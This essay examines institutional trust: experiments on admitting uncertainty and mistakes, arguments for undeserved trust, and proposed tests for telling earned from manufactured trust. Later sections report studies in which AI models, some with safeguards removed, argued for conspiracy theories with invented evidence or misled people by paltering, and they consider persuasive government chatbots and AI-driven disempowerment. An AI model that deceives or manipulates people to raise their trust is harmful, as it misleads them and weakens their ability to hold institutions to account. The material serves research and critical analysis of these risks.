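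Climategate is a poor example of openness backfiring because the scientists had not opened their files to the public. Among other things, the public learned that they had been reluctant to share them.

Hyde's third example is animal research in Britain, where Hyde says openness has consistently backfired. Hyde cites a two-page article from 2002 by Douglas Black, which has the same title as a book O'Neill published that year. British research organisations signed their main agreement to be open about animal experiments in 2014, so the article cannot show how the public responded to that agreement. A fall in support for such experiments would also be hard to interpret, because a person who learns what happens in a laboratory and objects to it may still believe everything the scientists say.

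### Admitting uncertainty

Experiments give a better test because researchers can control who makes an admission and what they say. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only one figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Everyone then rated the number and the people who wrote the report on a seven-point scale.

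| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the writers |
|---|---|---|
| Figure only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure and vague sentence | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range had no detectable effect on either kind of trust, while the vague sentence lowered trust in the number by one point and trust in the writers by about a third of a point. When van der Bles and colleagues pooled all four experiments, the range did lower trust in the number, but only by 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for the vague sentence. The pattern held even for immigration figures, and people who disliked immigration and people who welcomed it reacted to the uncertainty in much the same way.

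On the BBC website, 1,531 readers answered questions about a real article on unemployment. Some read that the rate was 3.9%, "between 3.7% and 4.1%", and others read only 3.9%. Those who saw the range thought the figure less certain, but they did not trust it or the statisticians detectably less. These readers had chosen to take part and already trusted the statisticians, so the result may not hold for a hostile audience.

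An office that publishes ranges can therefore expect to lose very little trust, but it shouldn't expect to gain any. Admitting uncertainty in numbers didn't detectably increase people's trust in a source in any of these experiments.

People seem to react more to how an institution expresses uncertainty than to how much there is. When the researchers halved or doubled the width of the range, people's sense of how uncertain the number was barely changed. Another experiment reported a fall in unemployment of 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000. That range is wide enough to justify relying much less on the 116,000, but trust in the figure hardly changed. When the article gave the same range as "±99,000", trust fell by about half a point. A statistics office with very rough figures could therefore publish its ranges honestly and still be trusted more than its figures deserve.

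Other research on uncertainty is mixed. The title of Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, states a result similar to that of van der Bles and colleagues. But *Broad Medical Uncertainty and the ethical obligation for openness* cites evidence that people who give a range for a health risk can become less credible.

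Admitting uncertainty may help an institution keep trust later. Hyde (2026), in *Patients might distrust honest doctors*, concedes that some studies support this, and cites Dries and colleagues (2024), who found that admitting uncertainty protects against a loss of trust when official advice changes with the evidence. Experiments that measure trust a few minutes after a message miss this benefit. They would also make an overconfident institution look better than it will a year later.

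### Admitting mistakes

Admitting mistakes is a harder test of whether honesty raises trust than admitting uncertainty, because uncertainty need not be anyone's fault. According to *No harm in being self-corrective*, the public sees researchers as more trustworthy and credible when they criticise their own work and say they intend to reform it. In that case, candour raised trust more than the bad news lowered it.

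The same paper describes earlier studies of whole fields, in which honesty had less favourable results. Psychologists have been unable to reproduce many of their field's published findings. In one study, telling people about this problem, or about new practices such as open data, had no effect on their trust in psychology. In another, people who heard about proposed reforms trusted psychology less. They may have been surprised that psychologists weren't already doing these things, or thought the reforms too weak. The text they read also began with the failures to reproduce findings, which may have affected how they judged the rest.

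An admission can help the person who makes it and hurt their institution. A new hospital director who publishes bad infection figures might gain a reputation for honesty while patients lose trust in the hospital. If the director was honest and the wards were dirty, patients would be right to make both judgments.

Honesty about a conflict of interest can also raise trust when it shouldn't. Hyde notes that some patients take a doctor's conflict of interest as a sign of expertise and trust the doctor more because of it. But a patient who hears that a surgeon earns money from an implant has a reason to be more careful about the surgeon's advice, so trusting the surgeon more is a mistake, even though the surgeon told the truth.

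Hyde's examples also don't compare an admission with a lie. They show that bad news can lower trust, so hiding the news would have prevented the drop for as long as nobody found out. That is a weaker claim than the paper's title, *Lying increases trust in science*.

### Hyde's way out

Hyde thinks the root of the problem is that people idealise science. Many believe that it proves things beyond doubt and that good scientists have no financial interests, so ordinary facts about research shock them. Schools should therefore teach what science has found and also how it works, including how scientists correct errors and why somebody always has to fund their work. A person who knows that journals retract papers to correct honest mistakes will not take every retraction as a sign of corruption.

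This remedy would probably not raise trust scores. In Hyde's model, the typical person trusts science more than it deserves, and understanding science better lowers that trust while making it less dependent on politics. If the model is right, much of the trust that openness destroys was undeserved. Hyde admits that the model has little evidence so far and that more education of the usual kind can fail. Highly educated American conservatives, for example, distrust climate science more than less educated ones do.

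Hyde suggests that doctors teach patients about uncertainty themselves until schools change. A doctor might say that a new drug should work but might not, and explain what they would try next. This is close to the vague wording that lowered trust the most in van der Bles and colleagues' experiments, so a doctor who has figures should probably give them. But Hyde's doctor also offers a plan and is somebody the patient knows.

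Hyde makes a related argument about politics in *Ministerial propriety won't restore trust in government* (2026), whose title contradicts official British policy. In May 2026, a minister said in a written answer that the Prime Minister was committed to restoring trust by holding ministers to the highest standards, and pointed to a stricter code of conduct (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

*How do Citizens Evaluate Politicians?*, a British survey study, gives some support to each side. It found that trust in politicians mostly reflects how people think politicians behave, and that prior expectations add little. Better conduct should therefore raise trust if the public notices it. But ministers make the news far more often for breaking the code than for turning down a gift, so stricter enforcement could lower trust at first by exposing more offenders. The finding about expectations is also awkward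 for Hyde's argument, because if expectations matter so little, teaching people to expect less will not soften the effect of bad news. Science may be different, since few voters idealise politicians.

### Keeping a high score without hiding anything

An honest institution can avoid some of the loss of trust. It can state uncertainty as a range instead of in vague words. It can name the doctor or ward concerned, so that people don't lose trust in the others, and say how common the problem is, as Kanter and colleagues recommend for payments to doctors. It should also say how it is fixing the problem, and publish a failing before a journalist does, though the evidence for announcing it first is thin. Smillie and Scharfbillig add that reminding people of outside checks such as auditors and ombudsmen seems to raise trust. Unlike a logo, such a reminder gives people a reason for trust if the checks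 are real.

The rest of the loss is unavoidable if the institution is honest. If patients trust a hospital because they wrongly believe its operating theatres are safe, telling them the truth will lower its score. For ordinary failings the drop seems to be small. Even the national disclosure of payments to doctors, which drew hostile press coverage and earned doctors no credit for candour, lowered trust in them by only about 0.3 points out of ten. A serious failing could lower trust far more, and should, until the hospital has fixed it.

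Whoever sets a target for trust has to allow for the drop that honesty about failings can cause. If a health ministry cuts a manager's bonus because trust fell after the hospital published its surgical errors, it gives other managers a financial reason to keep their hospitals' errors secret.

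## Is undeserved trust ever worth having?

Suppose a health ministry with a bad record buys a good vaccine. People who remember the record have reason to doubt the ministry, and some will refuse the vaccine and fall ill. They would be better off if the ministry could make them trust it more than it deserves, at least for a few months. Being honest about its record might make things worse, as Hyde argues honesty often does in science.

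Many arguments for raising trust concern good institutions that people trust too little, rather than undeserved trust. If a ministry deserves a trust score of 6 out of 10 and people give it 4, a campaign that brings them to 6 corrects a mistake, and hardly anyone objects if the campaign is honest. If the campaign continues until people give the ministry 8, it has created undeserved trust, which is much harder to defend.

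### Compliance without enforcement

The OECD argues that trust makes people more willing to comply with policies and accept difficult reforms, so a trusted government needs less enforcement. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), a paper about the long-term risks of AI, cites the political scientist Margaret Levi for the similar point that democratic states collect taxes and keep order mainly because people comply voluntarily. If half of a country's taxpayers began to cheat, the government could not hire enough inspectors to stop them.

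Whether the public gains from following a trusted institution's guidance depends on how good that guidance is. Suppose a careful drug regulator approves 100 drugs, of which 95 help patients and 5 harm them, while a careless one approves 60 that help and 40 that harm. If a helpful drug adds one point to a patient's health and a harmful one subtracts three, then 100 patients who each take a different approved drug gain 80 points in total under the careful regulator (95 − 15) and lose 60 under the careless one (60 − 120). Trust that leads more people to take approved drugs therefore improves their health if the regulator is careful and worsens it if the regulator is careless.

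The vaccine is a harder case because the ministry is bad but happens to be right. Undeserved trust in the careless regulator would likewise persuade people to take its 60 helpful drugs, but also the other 40, since trusting the regulator more doesn't help anyone tell the good drugs from the bad.

People would be better off if a source with a better record than the ministry gave them a reason to trust this particular vaccine. Moore (2018), in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust*, points out that people rarely judge experts without help. They rely on "trust proxies", such as elected representatives, news organisations or campaign groups, to look into a matter for them. A doctors' association could vouch for the vaccine even if people still doubted the ministry. The case for undeserved trust is strongest where no such body exists, or where nobody has time to consult one.

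### Banks and self-fulfilling trust

Some institutions can do their job only if people trust them. Suppose a bank owes £100 to each of 100 depositors. It has £2,000 in cash and has lent out the rest. If it waits for borrowers to repay, the loans will bring in £9,000, giving it £11,000 to cover the £10,000 it owes. But if all the depositors want their money today, the bank has to sell its loans in a hurry for perhaps £4,000. It can then pay only 60 people, and the other 40 get nothing.

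Depositors should therefore leave their money in the bank if they expect the others to, and rush to withdraw it if they expect a run. Either expectation comes true if everyone shares it. The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published the standard model of bank runs in 1983.

This is a good argument for raising trust in a panic, but the trust is not really undeserved, because the bank can keep its promises as long as people believe it will. If a second bank's loans will bring in only £5,000 however long it waits, it will be £3,000 short whatever anyone believes, and a campaign that attracts new depositors will increase the number of people it lets down.

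Depositors can't easily tell a solvent bank from an insolvent one, so reassurance may not be enough even when it is true. When customers of the British bank Northern Rock queued to withdraw their savings in September 2007, the financial regulator declared the bank solvent, but the queues continued until the government guaranteed the deposits. The guarantee gave people a reason to leave their money there even if they still thought badly of the bank.

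The philosopher Philip Pettit's *The Cunning of Trust* (1995) describes another way that trusting people can make them reliable. Most people want others to think well of them. When I openly rely on you, I show that I think you are reliable, and you will lose that good opinion if you let me down. You therefore have a reason to come through even if you are not especially conscientious. A new police chief who knows the town is giving her the benefit of the doubt may work harder to justify it.

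If Pettit is right, giving people somewhat more trust than their record supports can be sensible. But the argument works only if they can lose that trust by behaving badly. The police chief has little reason to earn the town's good opinion if her press office can keep it whatever she does. Persuasion that makes people less likely to notice failures, as the Israeli environment ministry's logo and comedians seem to have done, weakens the incentive Pettit describes. The argument also fits individuals better than large organisations, where the person who fails the public often isn't the one who loses its esteem.

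### John's argument against full openness

The philosopher Stephen John defends a more controversial way of protecting trust. In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018), he uses climate science to argue that scientists have no basic duty to be sincere, open or honest.

On John's account, people who learn from a scientific body assume both that they should accept claims that meet scientific standards and that scientific institutions work well enough for their claims to meet those standards. Climate sceptics usually accept the standards but doubt the institutions.

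But many people judge these institutions by a false idea of how science works. Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, gives John's example of dogmatism. People may think that good scientists are never stubborn, although a new theory often needs stubborn supporters until there is enough evidence for it. If they then see how scientists really argue, they may conclude that sound research is corrupt. Openness might improve people's understanding of science in the long run, but in the meantime it could destroy fragile but deserved trust. With climate change, the delay could do great harm.

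John's argument against sincerity is the easiest to accept. A spokesperson for a scientific panel can properly report its consensus while privately disagreeing with it. This doesn't deceive listeners, because they want to know what the panel concluded.

If people would take an admission of uncertainty as a sign of incompetence, John would even allow scientists to state a more precise figure than their evidence supports, so that people come to believe something true. He calls this "well-leading", the benevolent counterpart of misleading. He keeps honesty as the default and says that scientists must not engage in "wishful speaking", which roughly means making a claim because it would be convenient for people to believe it.

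False precision is probably less necessary than John suggests. In experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, giving a range around a number barely lowered trust, so a climate scientist would usually gain little by leaving the range out.

Well-leading also has practical weaknesses. Moore observes that it can't work if the speaker admits to it, and it needs an audience that already trusts the speaker. It is therefore least useful with the sceptics John is worried about, and if they discover it, they will have a better reason for their suspicion. Figdor adds that scientific bodies compete for people's belief with news channels, companies and campaign groups. John assumes that people put science first. Where they don't, openness and honesty could help persuade them to.

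Moore also notes that John aims for warranted trust, so he is defending a way to raise trust that is too low. But well-leading could not produce warranted trust as Irzık and Kurtulmus define it, because listeners would be trusting a reliable panel for bad reasons. Like the saver who found an honest fund manager by tossing a coin, they could not tell if the panel later became unreliable.

### What happens when people find out

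Governments that deny bad news rely on the public's trust, and sometimes the news is true. At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, Chinese authorities reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for spreading rumours about a new disease. He died of the disease, and a few months after the reprimand the authorities declared him a martyr.

Wang and Huang (2021), in *When "Fake News" Becomes Real*, used a survey experiment in China to test what happens when a government denies a rumour that later proves true. One group of participants read a rumour about the government's policy on car registration. A second group also learned that the government had denied the rumour, and a third learned that it had later proved true. The denial initially reduced belief in the rumour. Participants who learned the truth believed the denial less and, according to the website Big Think, were slightly less satisfied with how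 the government handled car registration.

Three weeks later, Wang and Huang showed a new rumour and a new official denial to the third group, who had seen the government caught in a falsehood, and to newcomers who had not. The third group was much less likely to believe the new denial and remained less satisfied with the government.

The lasting disbelief is a serious problem because the next denial may be true. If a government uses undeserved trust to deny a real food scare, nobody may believe it when it later denies a false one, even though it would then deserve to be believed.

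The experiment measured belief in denials and satisfaction with the government, which are close to trust but not the same. Wang and Huang also point out that people in authoritarian countries seldom see official denials disproved, because few independent journalists can investigate them, so the experience may be unusually memorable. The effect could be weaker where voters already expect politicians to mislead them.

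### Why manipulation can be wrong even when it works

Undeserved trust harms people when they rely on an institution that fails them. A patient who chooses a bad hospital because of its advertising may die there. But some critics would object to the manipulation even if the patient recovered.

Moore compares John's argument with an older kind of medical paternalism. In a survey published in 1961, about 90% of American doctors said they would usually not tell a patient about a cancer diagnosis. Some feared, without good evidence, that patients would kill themselves. Even if not knowing kept a patient calmer, the doctor had taken away the patient's chance to decide about treatment or how to spend their remaining time. Trust in an institution affects similar choices, such as whether to seek a second opinion, lodge a complaint or vote for the opposition. Kelsall's *The trust-based communicative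 obligations of expert authorities* rejects John's position as a form of epistemic paternalism, which means managing what people believe for their own good.

This objection is weaker in an emergency. Few people would blame an official who exaggerated how safe a staircase was to get a crowd out of a burning building. The official could explain the lie the next day, and most of the crowd would probably forgive it. A ministry that spends years improving its image has no comparable excuse, and its persuasion would stop working if the ministry explained what it was doing.

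### Distrust as a check on institutions

Distrust can make institutions better. In Moore's account, it leads people to examine an institution and demand safeguards, and both make trustworthy conduct more likely. Moore's example is AIDS research, in which activists objected to how scientists ran clinical trials. The activists wanted trials that served patients better and did not reject medicine itself. Moore suggests that answering such criticism can improve the science.

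Scrutiny can also do harm. Moore cites the economist Andrea Prat, who compares judging fund managers by their yearly returns with asking them to explain their strategies. Managers who have to explain themselves may do what looks sensible to the client instead of what they think will work, so Prat favours judging experts by results where possible. That is good advice for investment funds, but it doesn't help with a forecast of sea levels a century from now, because people have to decide whether to act on it before they can check the result.

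The political scientist Pippa Norris makes a broader case for doubt in *In Praise of Skepticism* (2022), which draws on surveys of more than 650,000 people in over 100 societies. In her terms, cynical people underestimate how well an institution performs, and credulous people overestimate it. She argues that credulity, which gets less attention than cynicism in public debate, is dangerous too, and gives examples such as fake COVID cures and Madoff's fraud. The sceptic she praises is willing to trust but checks the institution's record and the safeguards against dishonesty. On this view, a campaign that made a cynical public credulous would replace one mistake with another, even though its sponsors could report a large rise in trust.

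Madalina Busuioc and Martino Maggetti, who study public administration, apply similar reasoning to governments' use of AI. In *AI Governance and (Dis)Trust*, they complain that research on public attitudes is full of advice on increasing trust in AI, which often ignores whether the systems deserve it. Trying to maximise trust regardless of how well a system works could create "manufactured trust", which Maggetti and Busuioc (2025), in *Worthy of Trust?*, define as inflated trust that does not reflect the system's quality. They accept that unconditional distrust can make government less effective, but they want citizens to keep a "healthy skepticism". Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, report that Busuioc and Maggetti's latest article recommends calibrated trust, which depends on accountability and demonstrated trustworthiness.

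Even a good AI system may not deserve the trust of everyone it affects. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) argues that distrust can be justified when people have good reason to believe that somebody is using the system against their interests. For example, a claimant could reasonably distrust a benefits office that uses a highly accurate fraud-detection program to look for excuses to delay payments, and persuading the claimant that the program is accurate would not address that concern.

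Manufactured trust weakens the pressure that distrust puts on institutions to improve. Managers who can win back lost trust with a chatbot may have less reason to improve the institution's work, as in the model of an institution rewarded for its trust score.

### If institutions come to need people less

Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove another source of pressure on states to serve their citizens. Citizens vote, but states also need them to work, pay taxes and staff the army and the police. A government that treats its people too badly loses revenue, and its soldiers may refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter even more than elections.

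If AI systems did most of the work, governments could raise most of their revenue from AI profits and replace many officials and soldiers with machines. They could then neglect citizens with far fewer consequences. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to their people. Nobody would need to plan the change, because governments would adopt AI when it was cheaper or when rival countries had it. Elections might continue but have less and less influence on what the state did.

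Manufactured trust would matter after the state has become less dependent on its citizens, though it plays no part in causing that change. Citizens would still have the vote and the right to protest, but they would have to notice that the state was neglecting them and agree to act. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI could at this point give states unprecedented influence over culture and behaviour, making it harder for people to coordinate. A government that could keep its trust score high by persuasion might neglect its citizens without losing an election.

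Persuasion could also weaken citizens' position before AI replaces anybody's job. A state that relies on voluntary compliance has to treat people well enough to get it. If a persuasive chatbot can secure the same compliance, the state no longer has to treat them as well. The OECD is right that easy compliance is a benefit when a government deserves trust, but the difficulty of enforcing unpopular rules helps restrain a government that doesn't. Manufactured trust would weaken that restraint by making those rules easier to enforce.

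The long-term version of this argument is highly speculative. It assumes that AI will take over most work, although Kulveit and colleagues themselves report that labour's share of American output has stayed at around 60% for over a century. It also assumes that governments with AI revenue will behave like the less responsive oil states rather than like Norway, which had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The argument also requires persuasion to sustain trust for years against people's own experience, but in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments most of its effect on opinions faded within months. The point about compliance is less speculative because it requires no further automation, but it also depends on persuasion that lasts or that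 the government can keep repeating.

Trust could stay high in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario even without manipulation. The state has less crime, less petty corruption and more efficient services, but its citizens have lost most of their influence over it. They could reasonably trust it to issue a passport on time, but on Hardin's account of trust, they would have little reason to expect it to keep looking after them, because it would no longer have much interest in doing so.

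### Where the two sides disagree

Defenders and critics of direct attempts to raise trust can both support honest efforts to correct trust that is too low, and both want depositors to stay calm when a sound bank faces a panic. John and his critics also share the aim of matching trust to trustworthiness.

John and Moore disagree partly about how well the public can judge institutions. John thinks that false ideas about science are common and slow to change, so telling people everything may lead them further from the truth. Moore thinks that people can judge well enough with the help of good intermediaries. Each view has some support. Access to mobile internet made people's views of their governments follow real corruption more closely, but a familiar logo made Israelis more lenient towards a bad environmental plan.

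The more important disagreement is about who should decide how much trust an institution deserves. Every argument for raising trust without good evidence relies on somebody knowing that the institution is better than people think, or that its advice is right this time. That person usually works for the institution and may be mistaken, but persuasion raises trust either way. The doctors in the 1961 survey were confident that silence was best for their patients, and the staff of a failing ministry may be just as confident that the public underrates them.

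Undeserved trust can be worth having in a short emergency, when the institution's advice is sound and no more credible source is available to give it. Relying on it as a lasting policy does more harm than good, because it leaves people less able to notice when the institution is wrong. A ministry that believes it deserves a better reputation can let outsiders inspect its work and publish what they find.

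## How can earned trust be told apart from manufactured trust?

One way to tell earned trust from manufactured trust is to compare how much people trust an institution with what outside inspectors have published about it. Researchers can also test whether a message would raise trust just as much if the institution were failing, and whether people still trust the institution after learning how it won their trust.

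### Comparing good performers with bad ones

As a formula, discrimination is:

D = T(good) − T(bad)

T(good) is the average trust in the hospitals, schools or tax offices rated good on independent evidence, and T(bad) is the average trust in those rated bad. The ratings must not come from the institutions themselves or from the people who answer the trust survey.

Suppose a country has 30 hospitals, and inspectors rate 20 of them good and 10 bad. The health ministry can either advertise all 30 or publish each one's infection rate.

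| | Trust in good hospitals | Trust in bad hospitals | Average of all 30 | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 64% | 46% | 58% | 18 |
| After advertising | 66% | 60% | 64% | 6 |
| After publishing infection rates | 66% | 30% | 54% | 36 |

Advertising raises average trust in hospitals by six points, but most of the new trust goes to bad hospitals, and patients become worse at telling them from good ones. Publishing infection rates doubles the gap in trust between good and bad hospitals, but a minister who looked only at the average would choose advertising, because publishing the rates lowers average trust by four points.

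In experiments, the Israeli environment ministry's symbols narrowed the gap in trust between its strong and weak plans, while the feedback that Jones and colleagues gave participants widened the gap in trust between reliable and unreliable AI assistants.

People who are more trusting on average can still be good at telling who deserves trust. Cook's *Trust in Society* describes experiments by the psychologist Toshio Yamagishi in which people who generally trusted others were better at predicting which partners would cooperate and which would cheat. Yamagishi suggests that distrustful people avoid dealing with strangers and so get less practice at judging them.

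The hardest part of this test is measuring performance independently. Hospitals can prepare for an inspection or falsify their records, as the veterans' hospital in Phoenix did with its waiting times. Official ratings may include patients' opinions, which makes the comparison partly circular. Some work, such as a foreign ministry's, has no agreed measure.

Errors in the ratings also make people look less discerning than they are. Suppose 70% of people trust each truly good hospital and 40% trust each truly bad one, a gap of 30 points. If a fifth of the hospitals that inspectors rate good are actually bad, and a fifth of those they rate bad are actually good, average trust will be 64% in the group rated good and 46% in the group rated bad, a gap of only 18 points. Researchers can reduce this problem by using the same ratings before and after a campaign, since the errors then shrink both gaps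 in the same proportion.

A wide gap doesn't show that the level of trust is right either. If advertising raised trust in every hospital by 20 points, D would stay the same, though patients might trust all of them too much. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024), a study of questionnaires about trust in AI, describes the ideal as "calibrated trust", meaning trust that matches the system's trustworthiness. Calibration is a stricter standard than discrimination and much harder to apply, because nobody knows what percentage of people ought to trust a hospital with a given infection rate.

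The test also needs several similar institutions to compare. A country has many hospitals but only one central bank.

### Trying the same message on a failing institution

Researchers can invent institutions to compare when too few comparable ones exist. To test a benefits office's chatbot, they could write two sets of records. In one, the office decides claims in two weeks and tribunals overturn 3% of its decisions. In the other, claims take ten weeks and tribunals overturn 30%. The researchers would give the chatbot one set or the other, along with the same instructions it follows in public use.

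Participants would read a short description of the office, with its record left out, rate their trust in it, talk to the chatbot and rate their trust again. The researchers would randomly assign which office each person heard about, and a comparison group would discuss something unrelated. If the chatbot gives people useful evidence, trust should rise when the office is good and rise much less, or fall, when it is bad. If trust rises about equally in both cases, the chatbot is manufacturing it. The researchers would have to tell everyone afterwards that the office was invented.

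The two effects also show what the chatbot would do to discrimination:

change in D = effect on trust in the good office − effect on trust in the bad office

In the hospital example, advertising raised trust by 2 points in good hospitals and by 14 in bad ones, so D fell by 12.

The closest experiments so far concern conspiracy theories and quiz questions. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI model then argued for or against it, and participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after. According to an automated fact-check, 91% of the theories were false. The models were allowed to lie except in the one experiment that required accurate arguments.

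| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

When allowed to lie, these models were overall about as persuasive when arguing for falsehoods as for truths. But arguing for the truth more often changed people's minds by a large amount. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the AI argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

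A fifth model, GPT-5.2, usually argued against the conspiracy theory even when instructed to defend it, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points.

Instructing the AI to use only accurate arguments cut its power to mislead by about two-thirds and left its power to correct almost unchanged. Its power to mislead fell partly because, in about 15% of conversations, the model didn't argue for the theory and often argued against it once it began to set out accurate facts. A public body could add a similar instruction to its chatbot at almost no cost.

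Accurate arguments still raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points. Costello and colleagues attribute this to "paltering", or misleading people with true statements, for instance by stressing suspicious details and leaving out their innocent explanation. A failing benefits office could do the same by having its chatbot talk only about the one kind of claim the office handles quickly, and an inspector who checked each statement would find no errors.

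In one of the experiments, participants also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they were to share it. After the AI argued against the theory, the share who would post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. No model raised that share by more than nine points when arguing for the theory. People seem to be more careful about what they tell others than what they believe. Asking patients whether they would recommend a hospital to a friend might therefore give a score that is harder to inflate than asking whether they trust it, though the experiment did not test this.

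AI can also persuade people of falsehoods. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), persuaders steered people towards right or wrong answers to quiz questions. Two AI models arguing for wrong answers lowered people's accuracy by 15.1 and 17.5 percentage points.

Jones and colleagues found that being right makes an AI more persuasive mainly with people who are already confident in their own answer. They pooled the conversations in which the AI disagreed with someone and its earlier record could not have affected the outcome. The AI persuaded people 81% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 71% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. They estimate that this gap was about 17 percentage points among people who were 90% sure of their first answer and about one point among those who were only 50% sure.

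Few people are 90% sure how well their tax office or statistics office works, so truth probably gives little protection there. It may give less when the persuader is an AI. Human persuaders succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones, whereas in the same experiment the AI succeeded 78% and 63% of the time. (The difference between these two gaps could be chance.)

Trying a message on a failing institution tests only the message. A ministry might run a scrupulously honest chatbot and still do its other work badly. The result also applies only to the system as tested, since one added instruction changed GPT-4o's behaviour so much. Somebody would have to repeat the test whenever the ministry changed its model or instructions.

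A harmless message can also fail the test. A government guarantee on bank deposits rightly reassures customers of both sound and unsound banks, because they will get their money back either way.

### Telling people how the institution won their trust

Telling patients how a hospital gained their trust shouldn't weaken that trust if the hospital earned it by reducing infections, but it might if the hospital used a chatbot trained to raise the hospital's trust score. To test this, researchers could tell a randomly chosen half of the chatbot's users how it works and what it left out, then ask all the users again how much they trust the hospital.

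Costello and colleagues did something similar with conspiracy theories. One participant was 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. The participant's confidence rose to 99% after the standard version of GPT-4o supplied invented evidence for this. It fell to 10% after the researchers revealed the deception and a second conversation corrected the false claims.

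Most people reacted less dramatically, but in the same direction. In the first experiment, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points on average, leaving it 5.8 points below where it had started. In a later experiment, the effect of arguing against a conspiracy theory survived the follow-up conversation. This is encouraging, because the better-founded beliefs outlasted the false ones. But participants were told immediately which claims were false, while a citizen might only read a year later that a ministry used persuasive AI, without learning which claims were false.

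Trust in an institution can also fall after a disclosure even when that trust is deserved, as probably happened with trust in doctors who had never taken a company's money. Researchers therefore need to compare the fall with any change in trust after an institution that used honest methods explains those methods in equal detail.

Trust that survives disclosure is not necessarily deserved either. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, people gave a reliability rating of 2.5 out of 7 to an assistant that had been wrong in all four earlier discussions. It still persuaded 61% of them to abandon their own answers in the last discussion. They had been unsure about these questions, and a fluent explanation apparently outweighed what they knew about the assistant.

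The three tests are more useful together. If people distinguish good hospitals from bad ones, hospitals' messages fail to raise trust when their records are poor, and patients still trust the hospitals after learning how the messages work, the trust is very likely earned. Failing one test is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove manipulation.

### Evidence that people can judge

To pass these tests, an institution has to do good work and let other people see that it does. Governments usually try to ensure this through accountability, by which they mean audits, targets, inspections and codes of conduct. In the auditing lecture, O'Neill says accountability should give an institution reasons to behave well and give everyone else evidence for deciding whether to trust it. She thinks many systems fail at one of these and some at both.

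O'Neill's example is the consent form that patients sign before treatment to show that the doctor has explained the risks. But the forms have become so complicated that many patients can't understand them, so they protect the doctor from liability but do little to inform the patient. O'Neill suspects that patients would trust a doctor more for a simple and honest explanation, but that explanation would not meet the official standard. Trustworthy doctors therefore have to spend time on paperwork that doesn't help patients recognize them as trustworthy.

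Simplifying the evidence can introduce other faults. School league tables are easy to read, but a table that counts high exam grades treats the same grade in any two subjects as equal, which many people doubt. O'Neill also rejects separating the two purposes, with "audit for the professionals, PR for the punters".

She supports her case by saying that accountability grew for twenty or thirty years while trust declined. This is weak evidence, since she later doubted that trust had declined, but her complaint about the forms doesn't depend on it.

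O'Neill's alternative is "intelligent accountability", which supports good work and gives non-experts evidence they can understand. Publishing more documents isn't enough. The British Academy's *Trust Trustworthiness Transparency* points out that transparency only puts material in the public domain, where people with little time or knowledge often can't find, understand or assess it.

O'Neill doesn't set out what intelligent accountability would look like in each field. For a benefits office, it might be a short notice showing how long claims like yours took last month, how many refusals a tribunal overturned, and which outside body checked the figures. A chatbot could produce such a notice from a 200-page audit, but it could leave out the worst findings, so readers would still need a way to check the notice.

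### The British code for official statistics

The system for British official statistics comes fairly close to what O'Neill recommends. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Code of Practice for Statistics 3.0* (2025) sets standards for the figures that government bodies publish on subjects such as jobs, prices and health. Its three principles are trustworthiness, quality and value. Under trustworthiness, producers must show integrity, lead responsibly, be transparent and respect data. Six more standards cover the other two principles, and include being rigorous, clear, and open about quality.

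In its leaflet, the Office for Statistics Regulation describes the trustworthiness pillar as building confidence in the people and organisations that produce statistics. This blurs the difference between trust and trustworthiness, because an organisation can build confidence without deserving it. The four standards are better than this description because they concern what producers do.

The Code also splits what O'Neill would count as trustworthiness, putting integrity under its trustworthiness pillar and competence mostly under its quality pillar. An honest and independent statistics office could therefore do well on the trustworthiness pillar even if its figures were unreliable. This was roughly the position of the Office for National Statistics in 2023, when an earlier edition of the Code applied.

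Departments publish statements about how they follow the Code. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement of code compliance* says that its production of statistics is "entirely independent from political influence" and that it reviewed its own compliance thoroughly in summer 2025. Both claims may well be true, but a department that let ministers alter its figures could publish the same statement.

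A department's statement that it follows the Code of Practice for Statistics is worth more when an outside body checks it. According to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *What we do*, the regulator is independent of ministers and separate from the bodies that produce statistics. It assesses statistics against the Code and labels those that meet the standards "accredited official statistics". The Department for Work and Pensions' *Statement of compliance with the Code of Practice for Statistics* says that many of the department's statistics have this label. A department can't award the label to itself, and readers can look for it even if they know nothing about sampling.

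### Signals that are expensive to fake

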